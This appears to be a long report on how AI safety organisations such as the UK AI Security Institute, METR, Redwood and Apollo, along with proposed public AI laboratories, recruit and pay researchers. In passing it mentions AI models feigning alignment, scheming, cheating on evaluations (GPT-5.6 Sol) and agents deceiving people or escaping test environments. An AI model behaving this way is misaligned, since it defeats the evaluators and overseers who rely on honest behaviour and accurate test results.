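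Irving also had doubts about his previous work, because safety work inside a company can speed up AI progress as well as reduce its dangers. He thought the benefits often justified this but found the arguments "uneasy to live in day to day", and he was relieved to do work he was confident was good. In the terms used earlier, he valued the public mission well above the company's.

The work appealed to him too. When he asked what he would do at AISI if others were already testing models, someone replied, "What do you think?" He went to the whiteboard and wrote a long list. Few employers let a recruit define the job, and a researcher might value that freedom whatever the work's purpose.

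Irving doesn't mention his salary in the essay, though he may be alluding to it when he calls the food acceptable and says there are more important things than free lunch. He wrote the essay to encourage others to apply, and AISI published it, so he had little reason to dwell on the drawbacks. It is good evidence of what motivated him, but it doesn't show how large a pay cut he took or would have refused.

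Jade Leung led OpenAI's governance team before she became AISI's chief technology officer. She also advised the prime minister on AI, a combination of technical and political influence that no company could have given her. She told The New York Times that the speed of the technology compared with institutions such as governments kept her up at night. That worry would be a natural reason to work for a government, though she wasn't explaining her career choice.

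Davies, a 25-year-old American computer scientist, came to AISI after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco. He now leads the red team, which is more responsibility than most companies would give someone his age. How much pay he gave up depends on the offers he had.

Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who helped found AISI and now chairs it, had backed Anthropic early. He sold his stake after joining AISI so that he would not have a financial interest in a company it tests. Anthropic's valuation rose from about $4 billion at the start of 2023 to about $900 billion in 2026. Ignoring dilution, a $100,000 stake at the lower valuation would have grown to about $22.5 million.

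Hogarth called the choice "expensive" and said it was not a trivial decision with a mortgage. But he was paid for the stake, so he knowingly gave up only the chance of a large gain. His decision is evidence of commitment, but it is little guide to whether a researcher would live on £145,000.

### How many staff, and how many leave?

The AI Security Institute (AISI) put its total staff at about 200 in a June 2026 advert for a new director. It counts more than 100 technical staff, about half of the organisation, and has separate policy, operations and strategy teams. The New York Times wrote in May 2026 that AISI had "roughly 100 employees", but that figure probably covers only the technical staff.

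Neither AISI nor Parliament appears to have published AISI's vacancy rate, turnover rate or average length of stay. In May 2024, a parliamentary committee praised the "impressive and growing" team AISI had built in its first six months and urged the next government to keep helping it recruit. Two years later, The New York Times still described recruitment as a challenge.

In late November 2026, AISI's website listed no open technical roles, though its cyber team was still inviting people to register their interest in case a job came up. AISI might have filled all its roles, spent its budget for the year, or been hiring through class approvals, which let it recruit without an open competition.

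AISI's leadership changes are easier to follow. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reports that Adam Beaumont, formerly head of AI at the intelligence agency GCHQ, replaced Oliver Ilott as director. Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell had taken over by 30 November 2026, when they published their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). AISI has therefore had at least three sets of directors in three years.

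Leung gave up her full-time jobs at the end of September 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) attributes this to personal circumstances. She remained vice-chair and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. Irving and Yarin Gal, a former research director, had also left by November. Irving had stayed at most two years and seven months.

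Irving left AISI to start Resolution, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI under control once it is far more capable than people. Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau of AISI's Alignment Team were among the founders, and others from the team joined them. The founders considered working inside an AI company, where they would have had better access to models. They decided against it because they might need to warn the public that the problem was harder than hoped, and because they thought the companies' safety research had narrowed to too few approaches.

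A public employer can lose staff this way even when they still care about the mission. People who joined AISI to make AI safer will leave if they think they can do more toward that elsewhere, and a new nonprofit can also pay them more. Irving told 80,000 Hours that Resolution could pay theorists well. Tom Reed, who hosted that interview, had tested models before their release at AISI. He also left for nonprofit work, first at the think tank GovAI and then at 80,000 Hours.

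Irving, Leung and Reed did not return to frontier laboratories. Three people are far too few to estimate how often AISI's staff do so, particularly since the government is unlikely to announce that a researcher has gone back to a company like DeepMind.

### Tours of duty

Some AISI staff call their job a "tour of duty", a limited period in government before returning to private work. The hiring exemption encourages this. The Civil Service Commission describes such exemptions as a way to bring in specialist skills "for a fixed period", so some recruits probably knew from the start that their jobs would end.

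A time limit makes a low salary much easier to accept. A researcher who leaves a $1 million salary to spend two years at AISI on $195,000 takes a pay cut of about 80% and gives up $1.61 million. If the researcher then returns to the old salary, the loss is 16% of the $10 million they could have earned over ten years, about the same share of income that Stern's biologists gave up every year in order to publish. Forfeited shares could increase the loss, and a better-paid job afterwards could reduce it.

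This may be why some people accept AISI's pay. They may be willing to give up 80% of their pay for two years but not for twenty, so AISI's success in recruiting them does not show that they would make a career in government at that pay.

Short stays mean that AISI has to recruit constantly. To keep 100 technical posts filled, it would need to hire 50 people a year if they stayed for two years on average, and 25 if they stayed for four. New staff also need time to become useful, and those who leave take their knowledge of particular models and companies with them.

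Short stays also use up the supply of willing people. In the invented field described earlier, only 20 of 2,000 qualified researchers would accept a 90% pay cut, which is enough for a team of 15 if everyone stays. If each of the 20 served once for two years, they would provide 40 years of work, and the team would run out of recruits after two years and eight months. To continue, it would need newcomers to the field, former staff willing to return, or higher pay.

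### Conflicts of interest

Staff who move between AISI and the companies it tests can have divided loyalties. A researcher who hopes to join OpenAI has a reason not to embarrass it. One who leaves AISI for a company may know the weaknesses of unreleased models from that company's rivals. AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, so it is evidently willing to find fault. But this doesn't rule out subtler bias, such as describing a problem more mildly or deciding to test something else.

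Shares are another source of conflicts of interest. Hogarth could sell his stake, but someone who leaves Anthropic for AISI this winter may have to keep their shares until the lock-up ends, probably in mid-May 2027. AISI could keep that person away from tests of Anthropic's models, but it would then lose their expertise on the systems they know best.

In September 2026, a dispute over another public body showed how sensitive ties between government and AI companies had become. Matt Clifford, who had advised the prime minister on AI, accepted a global lobbying job at Anthropic while planning to remain chair of ARIA, a government agency that funds research. Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister that this created "a clear conflict of interest" (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She asked what would stop commercially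 valuable information from reaching Anthropic, and whether some conflicts were too serious to manage by having a person stand aside from particular decisions.

Clifford resigned from ARIA three days later, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026), though Onwurah said questions remained. He was not on AISI's staff. His problem was holding two jobs at once, which a tour of duty avoids, but Onwurah's question about confidential information applies equally to a researcher who leaves AISI for a company.

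Strict rules on where researchers can work after leaving would make recruitment harder. If AISI banned its researchers from working for any AI company for two years after they left, a two-year tour would become a four-year absence from the industry. In the earlier example, if the researcher also earned $195,000 during the ban, the loss over ten years would double from 16% to 32%. AISI would probably lose some of the people who now accept its pay because they can return to the industry.

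### Why its small size matters

AISI's pay scale works partly because AISI needs so few people that it can rely on unusually committed ones, as NASA could. By the LinkedIn counts quoted earlier, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's AI teams together have about 26,000 staff. AISI's technical staff equal about 0.4% of that total, while 0.8% of American scientists and engineers worked for NASA in 1964. The comparison is rough, because many of the 26,000 are not researchers and many of AISI's staff came from elsewhere.

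AISI's methods also suit hiring small numbers of people. The Commission began by letting AISI recruit only a few people under each approval, and it monitors them closely. AISI's leaders can talk to every serious candidate for 50 jobs a year, but they could hardly do so for 500. A public body that tried to hire thousands without open competition would probably face more objections about fairness.

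Model access might be easier to maintain as the institute grew, since a company that trusted its security could share a model with 1,000 government researchers almost as easily as with 100. But computing power and influence would be harder to share among more people. A supercomputer that a hundred researchers can share would be crowded with a thousand, and only a handful of people can regularly advise the prime minister.

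AISI's small size also makes it vulnerable to departures. Several members of its Alignment Team, which ran a £30 million research programme called the Alignment Project, left for Resolution at about the same time as AISI's chief scientist. Resolution wants to employ 40 to 80 people within two years, and its founders acknowledge that they may worsen an existing shortage of experienced researchers.

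## Why do well-paid safety nonprofits and other public bodies still lack staff?

Civil-service pay norms explain part of AISI's difficulty in hiring, but METR, a Californian nonprofit that sets its own salaries, also struggles to hire. In August 2026 it had 35 staff and was advertising salaries of up to $503,000, about two and a half times AISI's top rate. Its founder, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that she would like a team many times larger. According to 金融界's account of the interview, she said METR could raise the money but could not find the people. Neev Parikh, a METR researcher, said the shortage limited the questions the team could study, especially about how models reason internally.

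In a textbook labour market, an employer that can't fill its posts is paying too little, and the shortage ends when it pays more. METR has repeatedly paid more:

| Advert | Yearly base pay |
|---|---|
| METR, research scientist, 2024 | $158,000–$365,000 |
| METR, senior researcher or engineer, 2025 | $257,795–$450,885 |
| METR (2026), member of technical staff, March 2026 | $285,548–$503,116 |
| METR, cyberforensics specialist, later in 2026 | $402,048–$578,583 |

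Between the first and third adverts, the bottom of the salary range rose by 81% and the top by 38%. METR had about 20 people in October 2024, according to its *Head of People* advert, so its staff grew by about 75% over roughly the same period. Higher pay may have helped, but the adverts are for different jobs. The companies' valuations were also soaring, which made working there more lucrative, so METR could raise its salaries a great deal and still fall further behind.

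Barnes was also describing work that METR could not take on, rather than vacant posts, and the amount of such work has grown quickly. After July's break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI asked METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, to help investigate. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access to company information similar to an employee's. Irwin (2026) reports in *Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* that the team has six members. That is about one in six of METR's August staff, assigned to a single company. METR has piloted risk assessments with five developers, and a team of six at each would take 30 people.

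New laws could greatly increase the demand for evaluators. A bill before the Massachusetts legislature would require yearly audits of companies' safety practices and an independent assessment of catastrophic risk about every four months. Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that designs standards for AI audits, called ongoing auditing "a really intensive ask". METR's shortage can therefore get worse even as it hires, because demand grows with every company that gives outside evaluators access and every state that requires audits.

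### The value of equity

METR's *Careers* page describes its base salaries as competitive with those of top AI laboratories, and job adverts support this. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Researcher, Misalignment Research* (2026) offered between $295,000 and $445,000 for a safety researcher. METR's range started about $9,000 lower and ended $58,000 higher. But the OpenAI job also offered equity and, for some staff, a bonus.

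OpenAI doesn't advertise how much equity such a researcher gets. Staff at its British subsidiary received about $1.92 in shares for every $1 in salary, according to the subsidiary's accounts. At that ratio, a researcher with a $445,000 salary would also get about $856,000 a year in shares, for a total of about $1.3 million. METR's $503,000 would be 61% less than that. The ratio is an average across all kinds of staff, so the true gap could be quite different, but even a much smaller share award would outweigh METR's advantage in salary.

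A nonprofit could try to make up the difference in cash. METR's staff page listed at least 25 technical staff in November 2026, and raising 25 salaries from $503,000 to $1.3 million would cost about $20 million a year. METR depends on donations and doesn't accept money from frontier companies' employees, which rules out many of the people who have grown rich from AI and worry about its dangers. Barnes's confidence about fundraising may not extend to salaries on that scale.

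The rules that make evaluators trustworthy also make some of the best candidates hard to hire. Anthropic wants evaluators who understand how tests of frontier models can mislead, for example when a model only pretends to share its developers' aims, but it also says they should not own equity in the company they evaluate. People who work at frontier labs are the most likely to have this knowledge, and they usually own equity too. METR therefore has the same difficulty as AISI with recruits who cannot yet sell their shares.

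Some people make the move anyway, as Joe Benton did when he left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 to join METR. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he argues that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety. He thought Anthropic had avoided an incident as severe as OpenAI's partly through luck. Like Barnes four years earlier, he wanted to judge the companies from outside.

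METR's president, Chris Painter, thinks more company employees might come if governments set up clear regulation. METR could benefit by becoming an auditor under such a system, but his argument is reasonable. An outside evaluator's findings now matter mostly when a company chooses to act on them. If a law gave the findings consequences, the job would do more good, and people who care about that would accept a larger pay gap.

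### How fast a small team can grow

Some of the skills METR wants are too new for many people to have. Its advert for a cyberforensics specialist lists experience investigating incidents in which AI agents deceived people or escaped from test environments. Very few such incidents had become public by 2026. A higher salary might attract most of the people who have investigated one, but raising pay can't quickly increase their number, so METR will also consider people who have investigated accidents or crimes in other fields.

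Other requirements are more ordinary. An engineer running METR's cloud systems needs at least eight years' experience, which plenty of people at technology companies have. METR competes with the whole software industry for such engineers, and pay probably matters more to them.

METR also selects strictly. Candidates may have to pass a coding test, take-home tasks and several interviews, followed by a trial of about two days in the office. If 20 people reach the trial and a researcher spends two days with each, that takes 40 working days, or two months of one person's research. Lower standards would save this time, but an evaluator's mistakes are serious. A weaker team might have missed GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating, for example, and misjudged what the model could do.

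New recruits also need supervision. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety and funds others to do so, plans to expand its technical staff from 15 to 30. In its advert for a *Head of Engineering (Research)*, FAR.AI explains that this means going from three research groups to five. Each group's leader has to choose its direction, mentor its members and still write code, according to the advert for a *Research Lead*. FAR.AI therefore has to find group leaders before it can make good use of most other recruits.

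A shortage of people who can train newcomers can limit hiring, whatever salary a nonprofit offers. Suppose 8 of its 25 researchers can train newcomers, each can take on two a year, and a newcomer needs two years before training anyone else. The nonprofit can add 16 people in the first year and 16 in the second. In the third year, the first 16 newcomers can also train people, so it can add 48. If two of the original eight leave for a company at the start, it can add only 12 people in each of the first two years.

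Experienced researchers contribute more than their own work to a small nonprofit, because each one allows it to take on more people. This is a good reason to pay them exceptionally well, and METR says it may pay "much higher" than its advertised range for very experienced and exceptional researchers. OpenAI's founders reasoned similarly when they spent heavily on Sutskever, though they wanted his reputation to attract colleagues, whereas METR needs people who can train them.

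The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, mostly hires through trial visits. Its advert for a *Researcher (expression of interest)* offers stays of one to three months, after which it expects to invite between a third and a half of the visitors to join full-time. It therefore has to host two or three visitors for each permanent researcher it hires. The center expects to skip this stage only for people whose research record is easy to judge, so newcomers take the most time from its senior staff.

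METR is also looking for staff outside the field. 3Blue1Brown's *METR* page, on the website of a popular mathematics video channel, challenges visitors to make a piece of code run faster on a graphics chip, or to cheat their way to a high score without an AI reviewer noticing. This tests whether a mathematician or programmer might be good at spotting the tricks that models use, even if they have never worked in AI.

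### What other safety organisations pay

If pay decided which safety organisations could hire, their salaries should predict which are short of staff. Redwood Research, which studies how AI systems might turn against their developers, pays the most of those compared here. 80,000 Hours' *Redwood Research* page lists two research posts at between $350,000 and $850,000. The bottom of that range is $150,000 above the highest salary the Center for AI Safety advertises for a similar job.

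Apollo Research tests models for scheming, or secretly pursuing aims their developers did not intend. Its *Governance Researcher (Expression of Interest)* (2026) describes Apollo as a "mission-driven startup", and at least some of its staff receive equity. Its *Evals Research Scientist / Engineer* advert offered researchers in London up to £200,000, 38% more than AISI's top advertised salary there.

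| Organisation | Job | Advertised yearly pay | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | Researcher | $350,000–$850,000 | Up to 10 staff |
| METR | Member of technical staff | $285,548–$503,116 | 35 staff |
| Alignment Research Center | Researcher | $150,000–$400,000 | – |
| Apollo Research, San Francisco | Security engineer | $214,000–$280,000 | New office |
| FAR.AI | Research lead | $170,000–$270,000 | 15 technical staff |
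| Center for AI Safety | Research engineer or scientist | $140,000–$200,000 | – |
| Apollo Research, London | Research scientist or engineer | £100,000–£200,000 | About 35 staff in Europe |

Among these nonprofits, higher pay doesn't go with a larger staff. In 2026 Apollo Research had about as many staff in Europe as METR had in total, although it paid much less. Most technical work pays less in London than in San Francisco, so Apollo's recruits may have had lower-paid alternatives. Redwood had five open roles when 80,000 Hours estimated its staff at no more than ten. It may have been expanding quickly rather than struggling to fill old posts, and the job board's estimate could be out of date.

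The adverts suggest that these organisations feel pressure to pay more. Apollo Research writes in its security advert that it will be looking to "meaningfully raise salaries soon". Some of that pressure comes from competition with one another. METR's staff page now lists Ryan Greenblatt, previously one of Redwood's best-known researchers. His move may have put him where he can do the most good, but it didn't add a researcher to the field. If every safety nonprofit raised its pay to attract the others' staff, they would all spend more without adding to their combined staff. The Manhattan Project's laboratories began to poach from each other in a similar way in 1946.

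### Many applicants, few experienced researchers

Far more people want to enter AI safety than the field's training programmes can take. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) cites estimates from May 2026 that selective full-time programmes accept between 3% and 10% of applicants. Anthropic's fellowship accepted about 1.6% of more than 2,000 applicants, or roughly 32 people. Barnes's complaint that there are too few people seems hard to reconcile with the fellowship's some 60 applicants for each place.

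Part of the explanation is that the same people apply to several programmes. Suppose 2,000 people all apply to the same five programmes, which have 60 places each. Each programme accepts 3% of its applicants, but if nobody takes two places, 300 people get in somewhere, or 15% of the applicants. Low acceptance rates therefore exaggerate how many would-be researchers the field turns away.

METR still lacks staff mainly because most applicants are not the kind of people it needs. Many training programmes require neither a doctorate nor published research in machine learning. MATS, which cleverhack calls the largest and best known, pairs each participant with an experienced researcher for 12 weeks. It pays $1,250 a week, or $65,000 a year at that rate, and provides another $2,000 a week for computing. A participant who does well has finished one supervised project, while METR advertises for people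 who can lead large projects from the first idea to the finished system.

The low stipends are weak evidence that participants are making a sacrifice. A software engineer who leaves a $300,000 job for MATS takes a 78% pay cut, but only for 12 weeks, and may get a much better job at the end. According to cleverhack, MATS often leads to a job at an AI laboratory. Many mentors come from the major laboratories, which can see how a participant works before making an offer. A nonprofit that donates its researchers' time to training may therefore be training future staff for its competitors, though some of those people will do safety research at the laboratories.

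MATS has started to fill the gap between a first project and an experienced job. Participants can extend the 12-week program by 6 to 12 months. A separate residency employs up to 30 researchers a year for 6 to 24 months on salaries of $155,000 to $285,000, the top of which is almost exactly METR's lowest salary. Someone who began in January 2027 and completed all three stages would finish between spring 2028 and spring 2030. Higher salaries at METR could persuade more people to start this training now, but it would be years before METR could hire most of them.

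Kevin Frazier, who teaches law at the University of Texas, including some of the skills auditors need, told Irwin that "the AI universe is a very small one". He meant people who can answer questions about both the technology and how companies govern themselves. So hundreds of capable beginners can compete for a few dozen places while an evaluator cannot find someone who can run an investigation alone.

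### The American and European bodies

Governments could employ more evaluators themselves, but Irwin reports that most people working on independent audits in the United States expect bureaucracy to make the government too slow and politics to interfere with staffing and funding. The experience of the American and European bodies suggests that these problems are separate from low pay and that raising pay would solve only part of the staffing shortage.

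The American counterpart to AISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the federal standards agency, NIST. In 2025, ordinary federal salaries could not exceed $195,200, nearly the same as the roughly $195,000 that AISI advertises at its top level. The two differed much more in job security and in who could apply than in top pay.

New federal employees normally spend a year or two on probation, when they are easy to dismiss. CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, began work in 2024, so many of its staff were still on probation when Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025. That winter his administration froze most civilian hiring and dismissed thousands of probationary workers across the government. People who had given up company salaries for public service now risked losing their government jobs too.

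Higher pay can offset some of this risk. Suppose a recruit earning $195,200 thinks there is a one in four chance of being dismissed in the first year and then going six months without pay. The expected loss is about $24,000, so someone who is not especially cautious might accept the risk for a raise of that size.

A change of mission is harder to make up for with pay. The institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025. In June the Commerce Department renamed the institute, dropping the word "safety", and emphasised American competitiveness and national security. Some researchers may prefer the new purpose. But someone who took a large pay cut specifically to work on safety might now want most of that cut reversed, and the federal pay ceiling would prevent it.

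Nationality rules limit the supply of candidates at any salary. Most US federal civil-service jobs are open only to citizens. AISI accepts people of almost any nationality for technical work, subject to security clearance. As a nonprofit, METR can sponsor skilled-worker visas outside the annual lottery, so a foreign researcher in California may find it much easier to join METR than the federal government.

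The European AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees the most capable models under the EU's AI Act, faces different constraints. By 2025 it had more than 125 staff, including lawyers, economists and administrators. It has hired many technical specialists as contract agents, who normally have to be EU citizens and can usually stay in such a post for at most six years. When recruitment began in 2024, basic pay at the lowest specialist grade was around €4,000 a month. Staff pay no national income tax on it, and many who move to Brussels from another country get an extra 16%, but frontier laboratories still pay far more.

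A pay rise would help the AI Office recruit people who can already apply, but not British researchers in London, where DeepMind, AISI and Apollo all employ people with the right skills. The six-year limit matters less to someone who wants to work there for a few years than to someone hoping for a career, but it means the office will keep losing people just as they become most experienced.

The AI Office can get round these rules by buying help, as NASA did. METR has a contract to advise it on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI, which gives the office access to Americans it could not easily employ and to researchers who earn far more than its own staff. But METR is a nonprofit that had 35 people in August and is already short of staff, whereas NASA could draw on an aerospace industry with tens of thousands of engineers.

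In Washington, Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer told Irwin that they were writing a bill for the opposite arrangement, in which the government would do some of the evaluation until there were enough independent auditors. That would give private auditors time to train people, but in the meantime the government would have to hire from the same small group at lower pay.

### What a higher salary would buy

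If METR paid all 25 technical staff $1 million a year instead of $503,000, it would spend about $12.4 million more a year, and the gap with the hypothetical OpenAI researcher on $1.3 million would shrink from 61% to 23%. In the invented field of 2,000 researchers from the start of this report, fewer than 160 would accept a 61% gap, while more than 600 would accept a 23% gap. METR would have a much larger pool of experienced people to choose from and would probably lose fewer of its own staff.

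METR's size would still depend on how many newcomers its senior researchers could supervise, so the same money might do more if METR spent it unevenly. Offering $1.3 million to a few people who can lead teams would cost much less than a general raise and let METR take on more of the beginners it now has to refuse. But existing leaders would have good reason to ask for the same, as OpenAI's founders expected when they considered a better offer for Andrew Tulloch. The field as a whole would gain only if the new leaders came from AI companies or from outside AI, not from Redwood or AISI.

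Alternatively, $12.4 million would pay about 56 researchers in a programme like the MATS residency, at the middle of its salary range and before computing costs. That is nearly twice the residency's largest yearly intake, and many of them could be ready for senior work by 2029. Until then they would need advisers, who now come to the residency from AISI, CAISI, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic.

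## Could a mission staff a whole frontier laboratory?

METR and AISI each employ a few dozen to a hundred technical staff, and neither trains leading models. A public laboratory that trained such models would need at least hundreds of researchers. If it had to compete with Anthropic and OpenAI, it would probably have to pay much of what they pay. A treaty that closed the private laboratories would make recruitment cheaper, though it might put off some of the best candidates.

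### How many researchers would it need?

By the LinkedIn counts quoted earlier, Anthropic has about 5,600 employees, and OpenAI and Google's AI teams have a little over 10,000 each. Mentat's *The first frontier lab files* gives Anthropic roughly 5,000 in June 2026. None of these counts separates researchers from other staff, such as salespeople and lawyers. If a fifth of the staff do research, which is a guess, each company has between 1,100 and 2,100 researchers.

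Other estimates vary widely because they count different people. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to frontier research. A note to *Article IX* (If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies), the part of that treaty on policing research, cites David Luan, then head of Amazon's laboratory for general AI, who said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people "with a giant dollar amount of compute" to develop a frontier model. A laboratory needs both skilled contributors and people who can be trusted with that much compute, and the latter are far harder to find.

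### What the pay gap does to size

In the hypothetical field described earlier, 2,000 people are qualified and each could earn £1 million a year elsewhere. If willingness changes evenly between the pay gaps in that schedule, about 36 of them would accept AISI's top advertised salary of £145,000. A laboratory that needed 1,000 researchers would have to attract half the field, so it could pay at most 15% less than they could earn elsewhere.

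The result depends heavily on how many people are qualified. The table keeps the same invented shares of willing people but varies the size of the field.

| Qualified people | Share needed to hire 1,000 | Largest workable pay gap | Salary | Yearly pay bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 50% | 15% | £850,000 | £850 million |
| 5,000 | 20% | 36% | £640,000 | £640 million |
| 20,000 | 5% | 67% | £330,000 | £330 million |

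This is an illustration, not a forecast. Nobody has measured the shares, and a field of 20,000 would include many people who could not earn close to £1 million. The estimate by Scher and colleagues is too imprecise to rule out any row.

The most experienced people would cost far more. Suppose 150 people in the world could lead the training of a frontier model, each could earn £10 million a year, and the laboratory needs 30 of them. It would be hiring a fifth of the group, so by the same schedule it would have to pay each person about £6.4 million a year, or £190 million in total, even if hundreds of idealistic junior people applied.

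Even so, pay would be a small part of the laboratory's costs. *CERN for AI*, a 2024 proposal by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues for a European public laboratory, budgets €31.5 billion over three years, most of it for chips and the buildings to house them. The budget includes €4.5 billion, or 14% of the total, for 3,000 staff at an average of €500,000 a year. Doubling every salary would raise the total to €36 billion.

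A government willing to spend that much on computers could therefore afford to pay staff close to market rates, which AISI cannot do on its budget. But officials might still refuse, as they did when NASA asked for more well-paid posts that would have cost little.

### Competing with private laboratories

Private laboratories would raise their pay if a public rival were hiring hundreds of their staff. DeepMind prepared counter-offers on the day OpenAI launched, when OpenAI had only a handful of recruits. The companies can also offer shares. Garfinkle (2026), in *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first*, put Anthropic's value at $965 billion in June, so one ten-thousandth of the company was worth $96.5 million on paper.

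This competition could continue even under an international agreement on AI. Under a plan described in Axios' *First look* (2026), the United States and China would agree to a "verified slowdown", spreading development over perhaps a decade instead of a year. Several companies in several countries would keep building more capable models. According to *Introducing Plan A*, auditors would watch the data centres on each side, so that America could account for at least 98.5% of China's chips.

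Under such a plan, researchers could still work for a private laboratory, though slower growth might make its shares less valuable. For someone who earns £400,000 in salary and £600,000 in shares, a public job at £300,000 means a pay gap of 70%. If the shares lost half their value, the gap would fall to 57%, still far wider than the gaps in the studies of Swedish workers or American biologists.

### When only one laboratory is lawful

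*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes making a single international laboratory the only place in the world where anyone could lawfully develop advanced AI. Member states would ban all other training runs above a set amount of computing power, so a researcher who wanted to work on the most capable models would have only one possible employer.

Suppose the best-paid lawful alternative is then a finance job at £400,000. A £300,000 salary at the international laboratory would be a 25% pay cut instead of a 70% one. If the invented shares still applied, the number of people willing to take it would rise from 90 to 600.

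That probably overstates the effect, because people who earn less can spare less. A more cautious estimate uses the earlier example of a researcher to whom an extra pound matters a quarter as much when their income doubles. That person would accept £286,000 over a £1 million offer, and £200,000 over a £400,000 one, so when their best alternative falls by 60%, the salary they require falls by only 30%. If everyone in the field reasoned this way, about 240 people would accept £300,000.

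The treaty would recreate part of the wartime labour market, in which few employers offered better terms than Los Alamos for similar work. But it would not bring back the draft or limit what banks pay. Los Alamos also roughly matched scientists' previous salaries despite its advantages, so the precedent does not show that a sole employer can pay badly.

Researchers could also use their skills in other lawful jobs. MAGIC would not restrict AI for narrow purposes such as medical imaging and fraud detection, and Scher and colleagues make a similar exception for self-driving cars. Companies in these fields might pay less than frontier laboratories do now, but they could offer shares, ordinary offices and freedom from security monitoring.

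Others could retire. Someone who had sold £10 million of shares before the treaty would earn £300,000 a year at a 3% return, as much as the laboratory was offering. Colleagues who had not sold would see their shares lose much of their value, because the treaty would ban the main business of frontier companies. They would need a salary and would no longer have a fortune in unvested shares to wait for, but some would blame the governments now trying to hire them.

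A few researchers might work illegally, for a secret company or a state outside the treaty. Scher and colleagues would ban anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored buildings. Ideas are easier to hide than chips, so the draft treaty at If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies would also let inspectors interview people who once did the banned research and keep track of where they work. Its notes mention the International Science and Technology Center, which grew out of an American programme to secure Soviet weapons and paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research.

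That precedent suggests hiring researchers partly to stop anyone else from employing them. A laboratory with this aim would have to recruit far more people than it needed, including those who care least about its mission. Employing all 2,000 people in the hypothetical field at the £400,000 each could earn elsewhere would cost £800 million a year.

### What the proposals say about staff

Hausenloy and colleagues say MAGIC would attract the world's best researchers through "exclusive resource access, cutting-edge research, reputation, and funding", but they give no pay figure. They are much more specific about the restrictions on staff, who would work in separate compartments, undergo background checks and have their lifestyles monitored. Staff could go to prison for revealing secrets, and they could not work on similar AI projects after leaving.

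Each hiring condition removes some of the people who would accept the salary. In *Taking control* (2023), Hausenloy and colleagues propose that MAGIC hire from around the world, but they admit that security might require narrower recruitment. They would select people for expertise, freedom from conflicts of interest, security and a spread of nationalities. Suppose 600 people would take the pay, 70% of them have no serious conflict of interest, 80% of those pass the security checks, and 60% of those who pass are willing to live under the restrictions. About 200 people would remain. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest that a small network of up to ten laboratories could spare researchers from moving to a single site, though it would be somewhat less secure.

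How far a laboratory should exclude foreigners is a separate question from how well it guards its secrets. American chipmakers and defence contractors already employ people from countries to which they cannot freely export technology. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* describes how they use written plans to control who can see what, so that only a few staff need a special licence to do their jobs. An international laboratory could use the same method to employ Chinese and American researchers together, though perhaps neither government would trust it with the most sensitive work.

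Miotti also helped write *A Narrow Path*, a plan to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, for at least 20 years. Its executive summary describes the science that should eventually make powerful AI controllable, but not the scientists' terms of employment. One reader suggested that GUARD, the plan's proposed international laboratory, sell shares and subscriptions as companies do. GUARD could then offer recruits equity, but this would give them a financial reason to release products quickly.

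A long ban would also change who is available. Scher and colleagues propose halting frontier development, possibly for decades, and list a cautious, globally monitored AI project among the conditions for lifting the ban. A researcher who was 30 when the halt began could be 50 by the time such a project needed staff. The project would have to train a new generation, and experience of today's companies might matter little.

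The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, has published the most detailed plan for such a laboratory. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving it the freedom of a start-up and enough money for "competitive compensation". Programme directors would have wide control over hiring and spending, and most programmes would last five to seven years. Universities and companies would do the less sensitive research with their own staff, and in-house teams would handle the dangerous work.

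They recommend setting it up as a Joint Undertaking, a type of EU body that can combine public and private money and, by their account, set its own employment terms. But the closest existing example, EuroHPC, which runs Europe's public supercomputers, has struggled to hire. It chose restrictive employment conditions and nationality rules. In 2023 it added only 21 people, for a total of 36, and blamed a shortage of administrative staff and the difficulty of finding rare specialists. A new laboratory could have all the legal powers it needed and still adopt the same rules out of habit or political caution.

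The EU has not built the laboratory. The Centre for Future Generations has since argued that RAISE, a European scheme to support AI in science, could grow into its research hub. According to a commentary in Science Business, however, the Commission's initiatives are far too small.

### What CERN pays

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is probably the closest example of a sole laboratory. No company runs a machine comparable to its Large Hadron Collider, so a physicist who needs one cannot do the same work for a richer employer.

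CERN's pay is modest by AI standards. It has advertised postdoctoral fellowships at roughly 6,000 to 7,500 Swiss francs a month, or up to 90,000 francs a year, free of national income tax. An AI researcher who could earn a million francs a year elsewhere would earn 91% less at the top fellowship rate, or 85% less after tax if the million were taxed at 40%.

CERN has kept a staff of about 2,700 despite low pay. Many recruits start on fixed-term contracts, and more of them want permanent posts than CERN can offer. METR has trouble filling its posts, although its salaries are several times higher. CERN's experience supports the idea that a unique facility can attract people at low pay, at least when the best-paid alternatives are in other fields.

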